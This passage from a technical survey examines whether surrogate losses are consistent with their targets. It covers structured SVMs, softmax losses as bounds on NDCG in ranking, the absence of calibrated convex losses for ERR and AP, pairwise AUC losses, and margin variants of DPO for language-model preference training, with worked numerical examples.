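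Nowak-Vila and colleagues also reported that the loss is consistent whenever Δ measures distance along a tree. Fei and Luo (2026), in *Common Geodesics Do Not Guarantee Fisher Consistency of the Structured SVM*, found an error in this result. Suppose a Travel folder has three subfolders, for flights, hotels and trains, and Δ is the number of steps between the chosen folder and the correct one. A booking confirmation is equally likely to belong in each subfolder, and never belongs in Travel itself. Filing it under Travel always gives Δ = 1, while filing it in any subfolder gives an average Δ of (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4/3.

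The max-margin loss reaches its minimum of 2 when the scores are 0 for Travel and −1 for each subfolder, which selects Travel. It also reaches 2 when the scores are −1 for Travel and 0 for each subfolder, which selects a subfolder. The gap is 1 for the first set of scores and ⅔ for the second. This difference of ⅓ exactly offsets the difference in cost, so minimising the loss doesn't favour either set of scores.

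Fei and Luo prove that picking the highest score is safe for every distribution only if the tree is a single path, as with star ratings. Other trees fail only when some output has zero probability, as Travel does here. A different rule for turning scores into predictions would fix those failures.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues left open whether their necessary conditions are also sufficient. Fei and Luo show that the conditions aren't sufficient if the prediction is the highest-scoring output. In one counterexample, there are three yes/no tags and every combination has positive probability. The loss has a minimiser that selects combinations averaging at least 16/11 wrong tags, while the best combination averages 15/11.

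### A corrected loss

Taking the maximum in S(v, y) over probability distributions on the outputs gives the same value, because the average of Δ(y, z) + v_z − v_y under a distribution never exceeds its largest value. The Restricted-Max-Margin loss of Nowak-Vila and colleagues takes the maximum only over distributions for which y is an optimal prediction. Under the 0–1 loss, these are the distributions in which no output is more probable than y.

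For the invitation with scores a, 0 and 0, the restricted loss averages about 0.667 − 0.067a for a between 0 and 1. It reaches its minimum of 0.60, the lowest possible error rate, at a = 1, where Work has a clear lead.

The restricted loss is not an upper bound on the error rate. At equal scores the loss is 0.667, but the error rate is 0.70 if ties go to Social. Doubling the loss makes it an upper bound on the 0–1 loss. On an error, the allowed distributions include an even split between the correct and the predicted folder, which gives a loss of at least ½ before doubling and so at least 1 after.

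The doubled loss is 1.20 at the scores 1, 0 and 0, the same as the Crammer–Singer loss. At equal scores it is 1.33, while the Crammer–Singer loss is 1.00. The correction therefore loosens the bound at a bad scorer without changing it at a good one.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the restricted loss is also consistent for any task in which an output with zero probability is never optimal. Squared error on star ratings doesn't meet this condition, since 2 is the best prediction when half the ratings are 1 and half are 3. Another variant, the Max-Min-Margin loss, is consistent for every task, but it has a more complicated form and doesn't reduce to the hinge loss when there are two classes. Nowak-Vila and colleagues leave open whether the restricted maximum can be computed efficiently for large structured outputs.

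*Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007) proposes two other ways to repair inconsistent multiclass losses, either adding constraints that bound the scores or truncating the hinge.

### Separable data on which the inconsistent loss does better

A consistent loss isn't always the better choice when the scorer class is limited. Long and Servedio compared the Crammer–Singer loss with

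−v_y + the sum over all classes z of ln(1 + e^{v_z}),

which is consistent for unrestricted scorers. (This is not the usual softmax cross-entropy. It penalises each class's score separately, whereas cross-entropy compares the scores with one another.)

Their synthetic data had 100 features and ten classes. Each class had a target weight vector, and the correct label was the class whose vector gave the highest score, so a linear scorer could classify everything correctly. They built the ten target vectors from only two directions, which made many of them similar. They trained linear scorers on 10,000 examples for 100 passes, using the same optimiser and mild regularisation for both losses, and tested them on another 10,000. They ran this five times, with new target vectors each time.

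The Crammer–Singer loss averaged 94.4% accuracy, and the consistent loss averaged 87.5%. On one of the five data sets, the figures were 94.2% and 82.6%. Neither method reached zero error, which the theorem guarantees for the Crammer–Singer loss only in the limit.

For the consistent loss, they prove that a limit above zero is possible. Their construction has eight classes, with examples in eight evenly spaced directions around a circle. The classes alternate around the circle between 20% and 5% of the data each. Using each direction as the weight vector for its own class classifies every example correctly, and multiplying these vectors by 3.5 brings the Crammer–Singer loss to zero.

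The minimiser of the consistent loss gives the common classes much longer weight vectors than the rare ones. In a numerical solution of Long and Servedio's equations, an example from a rare class scores about 0.40 for its own class and 1.47 for each of the two neighbouring classes, so the scorer misclassifies every rare example and has an error rate of 20%.

The consistent loss is also an upper bound on the 0–1 loss, but linear scorers can't make it tight on these data. A perfect linear scorer gives high scores to neighbouring classes too, and the loss penalises those scores even when the correct class scores highest. Its average is about 4.78 at the minimiser and at least 5.03 at every multiple of the perfect weights. The Crammer–Singer loss depends only on the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. Long and Servedio's proof relies on this comparison rather than on the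 hinge, since it also works with a smooth function such as ln(1 + e^x) in the hinge's place.

Similarly, Zhong finds that losses in this family have no useful H-consistency bound in general when they use a convex function such as the hinge, but they do have such bounds for realisable problems.

### Measuring the degree of inconsistency

A yes-or-no verdict on consistency treats a loss that misses the optimum by 0.001 the same as one that misses it by 0.5. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, propose a finer measure, the function h(ε). Like ψ̃ for two classes, h(ε) is the smallest surrogate regret that can accompany a target regret of at least ε, here over all allowed scores and label distributions. For a consistent loss, h(ε) is positive for every ε above zero. A loss is consistent up to level η if h(ε) is positive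 for every ε above η, so minimising the surrogate leaves a target regret of at most η.

This measure can be worked out for the Crammer–Singer loss with three or more classes and the 0–1 loss as target:

1. A target regret of ε requires some class to have a probability q of at least ε.
2. If q is above one half, the lowest average loss is 2(1 − q), while scores that select a wrong class have an average loss of at least 1. The surrogate regret is therefore at least 2q − 1.
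3. If the probabilities are ½, ½ and 0, equal scores minimise the loss, and an unlucky tie-break gives a target regret of ½.

So h(ε) is zero up to ε = ½ and 2ε − 1 above it. The loss is consistent only up to level ½, for any number of classes.

Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, prove lower bounds on h for a different surrogate, the quadratic loss, which trains each output's score to match the negative of its task loss. This surrogate is consistent if the scores can vary freely. Restricting the scores can make it inconsistent but easier to learn, and the bounds show both effects.

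Suppose there are 10,000 labels in 100 equal groups. Confusing two labels in the same group gives a loss of 0.1, and confusing labels from different groups gives a loss of 1. A separate score for every label is consistent, but guaranteeing a target regret below 0.2 requires a surrogate regret of at most 0.000002. With one score per group, labels in the same group can't be distinguished, so a target regret of up to 0.1 may remain. But Struminsky and colleagues' bound then guarantees a target regret below 0.2 at a surrogate regret of about 0.00005, 25 times as large. In their analysis, the sufficient number of training steps grows with the inverse square of the required surrogate regret, so it is about 625 times smaller with group scores, other constants aside.

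They also apply the method to a ranking measure. With five items and predictions made by sorting one score per item, the quadratic surrogate is consistent up to a level of about 0.08. Making it fully consistent requires more scores, and prediction then becomes a quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard in general. The simpler version becomes more inconsistent as the number of items grows.

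## Search and recommendation: the softmax loss as a bound on ranking quality

A search engine scores every candidate page and lists the pages from highest score to lowest. The standard measure of such a list, NDCG, depends only on the ranks, so gradient training can't use it, just as it can't use the error rate. Many search and recommendation systems train on the softmax loss instead. When every item is either relevant or irrelevant, this loss is an upper bound on −ln NDCG, though the bound can be loose even at a perfect ranking. Some papers use the bound to explain why the training works, but the better explanation doesn't depend on it.

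### DCG, NDCG and the top-K version

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) gives credit for each relevant item, and less of it further down the list. A relevant item at rank r adds 1/log₂(1 + r), which is 1 in first place, 0.631 in second, 0.5 in third and about 0.1 in thousandth. If relevance is graded y = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the numerator is 2^y − 1.

A query with many relevant items can reach a higher DCG than a query with only one. Normalised DCG (NDCG) removes this advantage by dividing by the ideal DCG, which is the DCG of the same items sorted from most to least relevant. If a query has two relevant items, at ranks 1 and 3, its DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The ideal DCG, with the items at ranks 1 and 2, is 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so the NDCG is 1.5 / 1.631 = 0.920.

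NDCG@K gives no credit below rank K, in either the DCG or the ideal. It suits a shop that shows only K products.

### Four steps from −ln NDCG to the softmax loss

The softmax function turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Item i gets the share

p_i = e^(s_i) / (the sum of e^(s_j) over all items j).

The softmax loss for a query is the average of −ln p_i over its relevant items. Bruch, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, prove that it is an upper bound. For a query with n relevant items, their argument has four steps:

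1. The ideal DCG is at most n, because each relevant item adds at most 1. Dividing by n instead can only lower the result. This adds slack unless n = 1.
2. Since log₂(1 + r) ≤ r, the credit for an item at rank r is at least 1/r. This adds slack for every relevant item below first place.
3. The rank of item i is 1 plus the number of items above it. For each item j above it, e^(s_j − s_i) is at least 1, and for every other item it is positive. The rank is therefore at most the sum of e^(s_j − s_i) over all items, which is 1/p_i. This adds slack whenever two scores differ.
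4. By Jensen's inequality, minus the logarithm of an average is at most the average of minus the logarithms. This adds slack unless the relevant items have equal shares.

Applying Jensen's inequality again, this time across queries, shows that the average loss is an upper bound on −ln(mean NDCG), the target T here.

Suppose a query has relevant items with scores 2 and 0 and irrelevant items with scores 1 and −1. The relevant items rank first and third, as in the example above.

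| Quantity | Value | Minus its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.920 | 0.084 |
| DCG divided by n (step 1) | 0.750 | 0.288 |
| Average of 1/r (step 2) | 0.667 | 0.405 |
| Average of p (step 3) | 0.366 | 1.006 |
| Softmax loss (step 4) | | 1.440 |

Step 3 adds the most slack, 0.60. It is also where the sizes of the score differences enter, which NDCG ignores.

The proof requires binary labels. For graded labels, *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (Bruch, 2019) changes the weights on the items and obtains a bound on −ln(mean NDCG + c), where the constant c depends only on the labels.

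A method with a proven bound can still perform worse than one without. Bruch and colleagues compared softmax training with LambdaMART, whose designers specified its gradients directly and which has no known loss function. On a large set of web searches, LambdaMART's NDCG@5 was 5.3% higher with graded labels and 3.1% higher after they converted the labels to binary. On a second dataset, the differences were 1.7% and 0.7%. The smaller differences for binary labels fit the theory.

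### Where the bound is tight

Suppose a query has one relevant item and it is ranked first, so steps 1, 2 and 4 add no slack. The loss is ln(1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other items), where the lead is the relevant item's score minus the other item's score. This loss is always positive and tends to zero only as the leads grow without limit. With 1,000 items and the same lead over each of the others, the loss is 0.65 at a lead of 7 and 0.044 at a lead of 10.

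If some scorer ranks the single relevant item first for every query, scaling up its scores closes the gap between the bound and the metric, so the guarantee for bounds that are tight in the limit applies.

With two relevant items, the gap never reaches zero. Their softmax shares p add up to at most 1, so the average of −ln p is at least ln 2. Some papers sum over relevant items instead of averaging, which raises the minimum to 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, even for a perfect ranking. This minimum depends only on the labels, so it doesn't by itself change which scorer has the lower loss. But the loss approaches it only as the two relevant items' scores become equal, which NDCG doesn't require.

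Scaling up scores that already rank the items perfectly can therefore increase the loss. If the relevant items score 2 and 1 and an irrelevant one scores 0, the averaged loss is 0.91. Multiplying all three scores by ten leaves the ranking perfect but raises the loss to 5.00.

The gap also remains if scores are limited to a fixed range. Cosine similarities, for example, lie between −1 and 1, so a relevant item can lead the others by at most 2. With one relevant item among 1,000, the loss is then at least 4.91. Engineers usually divide such scores by a small number τ, the temperature. At τ = 0.1, the largest possible lead becomes 20 and the loss can fall to about 0.000002.

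### A bound that leads to the wrong ranking

In *Breaking the Top-K Barrier*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the softmax loss (SL) bound on −log NDCG as "ensuring that optimizing SL is consistent with optimizing NDCG". The bound doesn't ensure this. Bruch points out that the constant 2 is also an upper bound on the NDCG loss, and minimising a constant doesn't improve NDCG.

The softmax loss isn't constant, but it can still point the wrong way. Suppose every query has one relevant page and one irrelevant page, and a page's score is w times a measure of how well its words match the query. In 90% of queries the relevant page matches slightly better, by x = 0.05. In the other 10%, the irrelevant page is stuffed with search terms and the difference is x = −1. The relevant page leads by w·x, so the average softmax loss is

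U(w) = 0.9 ln(1 + e^(−0.05w)) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^w).

| | w = −1.2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary queries | 0.724 | 0.668 |
| Loss on queries with a stuffed page | 0.263 | 1.313 |
| Average loss | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| Mean NDCG | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| −ln(mean NDCG) | 0.404 | 0.038 |
| Gap | 0.274 | 0.695 |

The loss is lowest near w = −1.2, where the engine puts the irrelevant page first in 90% of queries. Its mean NDCG there is 0.67, although any positive w would give 0.96. The bound is valid, but a loss of 0.678 guarantees only that the mean NDCG is at least e^(−0.678) ≈ 0.51. Every ranking here meets that guarantee, because NDCG with two pages is never below 0.63.

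With two items, the softmax loss is the logistic loss applied to the difference in scores, so this is the same failure as on the four-group data set for linear classifiers. A temperature wouldn't help, because it only rescales w. Starting from w = 0, reducing the loss makes w negative, which gives the worse ranking. The two objectives are therefore not "consistent" even in the loose sense of moving together, which Yang and colleagues may have meant.

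### Recovering the order of relevance

An unrestricted scorer would rank the pages correctly for both kinds of query, since it can score each page separately for each query. More generally, softmax training over unrestricted scorers maximises expected DCG, even when people disagree about which items are relevant.

*On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Calauzènes and Usunier, 2020) discusses the query "jaguar", which may refer to the animal or the car. Suppose 60% of searchers mean the car and 40% the animal, and the engine has two pages about the car and one about the animal. Each car page is then relevant with probability 0.6 and the animal page with probability 0.4.

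If q_i is the probability that page i is relevant and the loss is summed over relevant pages, the average loss is the sum of −q_i ln p_i. It is lowest when the shares p_i are proportional to the q_i, which here means 0.375 for each car page and 0.25 for the animal page. Pages with larger shares have higher scores, so the scores rank the pages in order of q_i. That order also maximises expected DCG, the sum of q_i/log₂(1 + r_i), so minimising the average loss maximises expected DCG.

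This argument does not use the upper bound. At the minimum, the loss is 1.73 and −ln(mean NDCG) is 0.22, yet the ranking has the highest possible DCG.

*Is Softmax Loss all you need?* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) attributes DCG consistency to the same preservation of order. It also examines versions of the loss that need less computation for very long lists. Sampled softmax, which compares each relevant item with a random selection of others, is consistent only in the limit of many samples, and hierarchical softmax isn't consistent. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (Pu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) correctly lists the bound and DCG consistency as separate properties.

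NDCG divides DCG by the ideal DCG, which is 1 for people who want the animal and 1.631 for people who want the car. To maximise expected NDCG, the engine should compare 0.4/1 = 0.40 with 0.6/1.631 ≈ 0.37 and put the animal page first. The summed loss puts the car pages first. Averaging the loss over relevant pages compares 0.4 with 0.6/2 = 0.3, which gives the right order here but would give the wrong one if only 36% of searchers meant the animal.

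Dividing each searcher's summed loss by the ideal DCG makes the weights match in every case. *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods* (Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang, 2011) shows that several common ranking losses are inconsistent with NDCG and explains how to repair them. Bruch points out that the problem disappears if each query has a single click, because the ideal DCG is then always 1. It also disappears if each query occurs only once with fixed labels, because there is no disagreement about relevance.

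### Metrics that no convex loss can serve

Three other common metrics reward different orders for the same query:

- Reciprocal rank is 1/r for the highest relevant item.
- Expected reciprocal rank (ERR) imagines a reader who works down the list and, with binary labels, stops at each relevant item with probability ½. It is the average of 1/r for the place where the reader stops, counting zero for readers who never stop.
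- Average precision (AP) takes the share of relevant items from the top down to each relevant item, and averages these shares.

| Order of pages | DCG | NDCG | Reciprocal rank | ERR | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car, car, animal | 1.179 | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.442 | 0.733 |
| car, animal, car | 1.152 | 0.804 | 0.800 | 0.450 | 0.700 |
| animal, car, car | 1.079 | 0.816 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.750 |

Reciprocal rank and ERR are higher for varied results, so the best ranking puts the animal page in the middle. Bruch and colleagues prove that the averaged softmax loss is also an upper bound on −ln(mean reciprocal rank). The summed loss is at least as large, so it is an upper bound too. Minimising the summed loss puts the animal page last, and minimising the averaged loss puts it first. Neither gives the best mean reciprocal rank, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted scorer.

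Another convex loss wouldn't solve the problem. Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* (2012), prove that no convex loss is calibrated for ERR or AP. The jaguar query shows why for ERR:

1. Two rankings tie for the best ERR. Both have the animal page in the middle, and they differ in which car page comes first.
2. If a convex loss were calibrated, scores close enough to its minimum would produce only these two rankings. Both would occur, because a few extra searchers who want just one of the car pages would make either ranking the only best one.
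3. Take scores near the minimum for each ranking and move in a straight line from one set to the other. Convexity keeps the loss near its minimum all the way.
4. The car pages change places, so at some point they have equal scores. The animal page can't be strictly between them there, and breaking the tie can leave the two car pages next to each other. That ranking isn't optimal, which contradicts step 2.

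The same argument works for reciprocal rank. For AP, suppose 5 in 13 searchers mean the animal. The animal's page is then equally good in first or last place and worse in the middle. As it moves from one end to the other, it ties with a car page, and one way of breaking that tie leaves it in the middle. DCG avoids this problem because its best rankings always come from sorting by one number per item.

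Calauzènes and colleagues point out that the convex upper bounds researchers had designed for particular ranking metrics, including a support vector method for AP, are not calibrated for those metrics. The same is true of the convex losses that most participants used in a Yahoo! ranking competition, where ERR was the official metric. The impossibility result also covers the number of violated pairwise preferences. Developers also collect pairwise preferences on language models' answers.

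The later paper by Calauzènes and Usunier shows that a ranking metric has a calibrated convex loss exactly when sorting items by the expected value of some utility is always optimal. For NDCG, that utility is an item's gain divided by the ideal DCG. Whenever such a utility exists, least-squares regression on it is also consistent. More elaborate convex losses may need less data, but they don't extend consistency to any other metrics.

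Nonconvex losses can be calibrated for ERR, but they are harder to minimise. Calauzènes and Usunier found that, with eight items, ERR has several local optima for nearly 70% of randomly drawn label distributions. A local optimum here is a ranking that can't be improved by swapping two neighbouring items.

### Pairwise hinge loss and AUC

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the share of relevant-irrelevant item pairs in which the relevant item scores higher, with ties counting half. Ranking items by their probability of being relevant maximises AUC, as Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels*. A common surrogate applies a margin loss to the difference between the scores in each pair.

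Gao and Zhou (2012) prove in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* that the hinge loss fails here even with unrestricted scorers. For any single pair, the average hinge loss is lowest when the more likely item scores exactly 1 higher than the other. Three items with different probabilities can't satisfy this for every pair, because if the first scores 1 above the second and the second scores 1 above the third, the first scores 2 above the third.

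Suppose three equally common items are relevant with probabilities 30%, 50% and 55%. The hinge loss is lowest when their scores are 0, 1 and 1, which leaves the second and third items tied. Raising the third item's score by a small ε reduces the expected loss from comparing it with the second by (0.55 − 0.50)ε = 0.05ε. But the third item already leads the first by 1, so a larger lead only adds to the loss. It adds ε whenever the first item is relevant and the third isn't, which happens with probability 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135. Breaking the tie in the right order therefore raises the expected loss by 0.135ε − 0.05ε = 0.085ε, and putting the two items slightly in the wrong order raises it only slightly.

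In binary classification, the hinge loss's kink at a margin of 1 was harmless because each input had its own score. Here the scores can still be chosen freely, but the loss depends on the differences between them, which can't all vary independently. Gao and Zhou prove that a convex, non-increasing loss is consistent with AUC if it is differentiable everywhere and has a negative slope at zero. The logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses all qualify.

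### Counting only the first K places

Softmax training optimises the ranking of the whole list, which may worsen the top results that people see. Suppose a shop shows only the five top-ranked products in its catalogue, and a customer would like two products from the whole catalogue. Ranking those two 6th and 7th gives an NDCG of 0.42, while ranking them 5th and 1,000th gives 0.30. But the first ranking has an NDCG@5 of zero, and the second has 0.24.

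Yang and colleagues designed a loss called SL@K for this situation. It multiplies each relevant item's term in the summed softmax loss by a weight,

1/(1 + e^(−(s_i − β)/τ_w)),

where β is the K-th highest score and τ_w is a second temperature. The weight is ½ for an item exactly at the threshold, approaches 1 for items far above it and shrinks for items below it. Sorting a whole catalogue for every user would be slow, so they estimate β from the user's relevant items and a random sample of others.

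The SL@K paper proves that its loss is an upper bound on −ln DCG@K if at least two relevant items are in the top K. If only one is, the loss is an upper bound on −½ ln DCG@K. The bound isn't tight at the optimum, although the paper calls it tight. If K = 2 and there are two relevant items, the loss under a perfect ranking is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while −ln DCG@2 is −0.49.

The proof doesn't cover rankings with no relevant item in the top K. If all the relevant items fall far below the threshold, their weights shrink faster than their softmax terms grow, so the loss tends to zero as the ranking approaches the worst possible. Yang and colleagues report that training almost always keeps a relevant item in the top K, and their settings hold the weights between 0.1 and 1, which prevents the loss from vanishing.

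Across four datasets, three recommendation models and two metrics, SL@20 beat the best competing loss by an average of 6.03% in relative terms. The average gain was about 7.3% in NDCG@20 and 4.8% in Recall@20, the share of relevant items that reach the top 20. On the largest dataset, with a standard matrix-factorisation model, NDCG@20 rose from 0.1227 to 0.1269.

It is less clear that the gain comes from cutting off the list at the right place. On a dataset of health products, NDCG@5 was 0.0922 with the ordinary softmax loss, 0.1080 with SL@5 and 0.1071 with SL@100. A loss designed for the top 100 kept about 94% of the improvement in the top five, although a cut-off of 100 still excludes most of a catalogue of 1,200 items.

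Noisy data may be part of the explanation. Accidental clicks produce "relevant" items with low scores, and SL@K gives these less weight. When Yang and colleagues added false clicks to the training data, SL@K's advantage over the softmax loss grew to as much as 24%.

### From one metric to another

Teams often tune a system on one metric and judge it by another. *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) proves that AUC, NDCG and AP all have the same optimal scorers when labels are binary. The result doesn't apply to the jaguar query, where different metrics favoured different orders, because it assumes that items and their labels are drawn independently, and the two car pages are always relevant to the same people.

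Even when two metrics share an optimum, a small regret on one can mean a large regret on the other. Pu and colleagues derive the largest factor by which regret can grow from one metric to another. Suppose the only relevant item in a list of 1,000 slips from first place to second. Only one of 999 pairs is in the wrong order, so AUC falls by 0.001, but NDCG falls by 0.369. The factor from AUC to NDCG is therefore about 369, and it grows in proportion to the length of the list.

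In the other direction, their formula gives a factor of about 69 for the same list, and this factor grows only as the square of the logarithm of the list's length. For a million items, the first factor is about 369,000 and the second about 275. A good NDCG is therefore much stronger evidence of a good AUC than the reverse, although both factors describe worst cases.

Their experiment on MovieLens, a set of film ratings, fits this pattern. A pairwise logistic loss had a slightly higher AUC than ListNet, which uses the softmax loss (0.9212 compared with 0.9207), but ListNet had the higher NDCG@10 (0.2434 compared with 0.2349).

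## Preference training of language models: the logistic loss and the order of answers

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), applies the logistic loss to the difference between the two answers' scores. Divided by ln 2, this loss is an upper bound on the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. One theorem from 2026 shows that a model with a nearly minimal loss can still put every pair in the wrong order, while another from the same year gives an upper bound on the ordering error in terms of the loss. Both theorems are correct, and they don't conflict because they compare the model with different alternatives.

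### From pairs of answers to a loss

A language model's policy π gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). The older method of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first fit a reward function r to raters' choices between answers. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer y to y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). They then train the policy to produce answers with a high reward, but penalise it for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before preference training. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

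The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, set out, is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β ln(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues, who proposed DPO in 2023, could therefore skip the reward model and train the policy directly, with the score

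s(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The margin m of a pair is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 1% and the other answer 2%. If training raises the preferred answer's probability to 3% and leaves the other's unchanged, the margin rises from 0 to 0.1 × ln 3 ≈ 0.11 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.640. Real answers are long and have far smaller probabilities, but the loss depends only on ratios of probabilities.

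The target T is the ordering error, the share of pairs with margin m ≤ 0. As in binary classification, the average loss divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on T. At the start of training every margin is zero, and both T and the bound equal 1. Once training moves the margins from zero, the gap between T and the bound closes only if the margins of all pairs grow without limit, and the average loss can stay low while they do so only if raters agree.

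### A pair that no model can separate

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask whether any H-consistency bound, which limits target regret by surrogate regret within a scorer class, can be useful for losses like DPO's. They make three assumptions about the class:

- For every ε > 0 there is a pair of answers whose scores differ by less than ε under every scorer in the class. They call this equicontinuity, although the usual definition is stronger.
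- For any single pair and either preference, some scorer orders the pair correctly. They call this regularity.
- The class contains the scorer that is zero everywhere. For DPO this is the reference policy itself.

Under these assumptions, if Γ is non-decreasing and continuous at zero, and the bound holds for every scorer and every population, then Γ(t) is at least 1 for every t. An ordering error can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about it.

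The proof needs only one pair. With ε = 0.01 and the scores on a unit scale, it goes like this:

1. The population consists of a single pair whose scores never differ by more than 0.01, and every rater prefers the second answer.
2. Some scorer orders the pair correctly, so the lowest ordering error is 0. The lowest loss is at least ln(1 + e^(−0.01)) ≈ 0.688.
3. The zero scorer has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so its surrogate regret is at most about 0.005. Mohri and Zhong break ties in favour of the first answer, so its ordering error is 1.
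4. With only one pair, both minimisability gaps are zero. Γ(0.005) must therefore be at least 1, and smaller values of ε extend this to Γ(0).

Limiting the newsletter's scores to a narrow range also reduced how much a wrong sign added to the loss. Here the range is so narrow that a wrong sign adds almost nothing.

The tie convention matters little. If a tie counted as half an error, the zero scorer's ordering error would be ½. But regularity also applies with the preference reversed, so the class contains a scorer that scores the wrong answer strictly higher. Its loss is at most ln(1 + e^0.01) ≈ 0.698, so its surrogate regret is at most 0.01. Its ordering error is 1 under either convention.

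The choice of pair matters much more. Suppose 5% of the pairs in a real data set are this hard to separate. Misordering all of them instead of ordering them correctly adds at most 0.0005 to the average loss, but it also adds only five percentage points to the ordering error. The misordering may be harmless if the two answers say the same thing in different words, but less so if they differ in one crucial detail, such as the dose of a drug.

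The assumptions also rule out classes that allow us to multiply scores by any positive number, since we can then make any nonzero difference as large as we like, and no pair's scores stay within 0.01 of each other. Mohri and Zhong use this kind of scaling to prove that DPO is consistent when there are finitely many pairs, raters always agree, and some model orders every pair correctly. The negative theorem needs infinitely many pairs as well as limited scores. With finitely many, one pair's scores would have to stay within every ε of each other, so they would always be equal, which regularity forbids. Part of the proof still applies to a finite set, because if one pair's scores stay within 0.01 of each other, a bound is useless for surrogate regrets of 0.01 or more.

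Even on the pair in the proof, the exact minimiser of the loss scores the right answer higher. Only scorers whose loss is slightly above the minimum get the order wrong, whereas for linear classifiers the minimiser itself had an error rate of 90%. The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that "minimizing the surrogate loss to zero" can leave a high ranking error. If the average loss is 0.01, the model misorders at most 1.4% of pairs, because each misordered pair contributes at least ln 2. The surrogate regret can be close to zero while the ordering error is 1, but the loss cannot.

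### Adding a margin

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to require a margin γ. Suppose every scorer in the class separates every pair by at least γ, and some scorers separate it by exactly γ in either direction. Then, if the minimisability gaps are zero, the target regret is at most the surrogate regret divided by γ. With γ = 0.5, a surrogate regret of 0.02 limits the target regret to 0.04. But a model whose scores vary continuously with the prompt can't meet this requirement if it prefers one answer for some prompts and the other for others, because the difference between the two scores has to pass through zero.

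They therefore put the margin into the loss, which becomes ln(1 + e^(γ − m)). Their guarantee for this loss contains a surrogate regret, two minimisability gaps and an "approximation gap". If we write out the definitions, most of these terms cancel and leave

T(s) ≤ U_γ(s) / ln(1 + e^γ),

where U_γ is the average of the new loss. Mohri and Zhong also give this simpler inequality. It says only that the new loss, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the ordering error. Since it holds for γ = 0 too, it doesn't support their description of the margin as necessary for consistency.

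The margin does not help with the pair in the proof either. With γ = 1, the scaled loss is 1 for the zero scorer and 0.994 for the best scorer in the class, compared with 1 and 0.993 without the margin.

A margin may still help in practice, because it makes the loss steeper on pairs that the model already orders correctly. At m = 1, for example, the slope has size 0.27 without a margin and 0.50 with γ = 1. Ordinary DPO can also produce wide margins if training runs long enough. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, approximate the model as linear in its weights and assume that some change in the weights orders every training pair correctly. The weights then move towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a change of a given size.

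Using the same margin for every pair pushes the model to separate the scores of two answers that differ only in wording, even though those scores should be nearly the same. Mohri and Zhong's structure-aware method, SA-DPO, makes the margin proportional to a distance between the answers, such as one minus the cosine similarity of vectors that represent their meaning. For near-synonyms the margin is close to zero and SA-DPO is almost the same as DPO. It therefore changes little for the pairs that the negative theorem relies on, which is reasonable if their order is unimportant.

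Mohri and Zhong also recommend losses that rise more steeply on misordered pairs. If score differences can't exceed 1 and γ = 2, the scaled bound can't fall below 0.62 for the logistic loss or 0.30 for the cubic hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)³. The cubic hinge loss therefore gives a stronger guarantee but not necessarily a better ordering, since a model could order every pair correctly with either loss. Steeper losses give more influence to a few badly misordered pairs, which was a disadvantage for linear classifiers.

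In their main experiments, Mohri and Zhong compared SA-DPO with DPO and with SimPO, which uses a fixed margin and no reference policy. They trained Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback data set and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla's DPO-Mix-7k, and grouped the test pairs by how similar the two answers were. The table gives ordering accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
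|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct answers | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar answers | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct answers | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, similar answers | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

The largest gain is on the most ambiguous pairs, where SA-DPO's margin should be smallest, so the gain may come from what the model learns on other pairs. In a direct comparison of new answers from the Qwen models, the automatic judge PairRM preferred SA-DPO's to DPO's 58.5% of the time.

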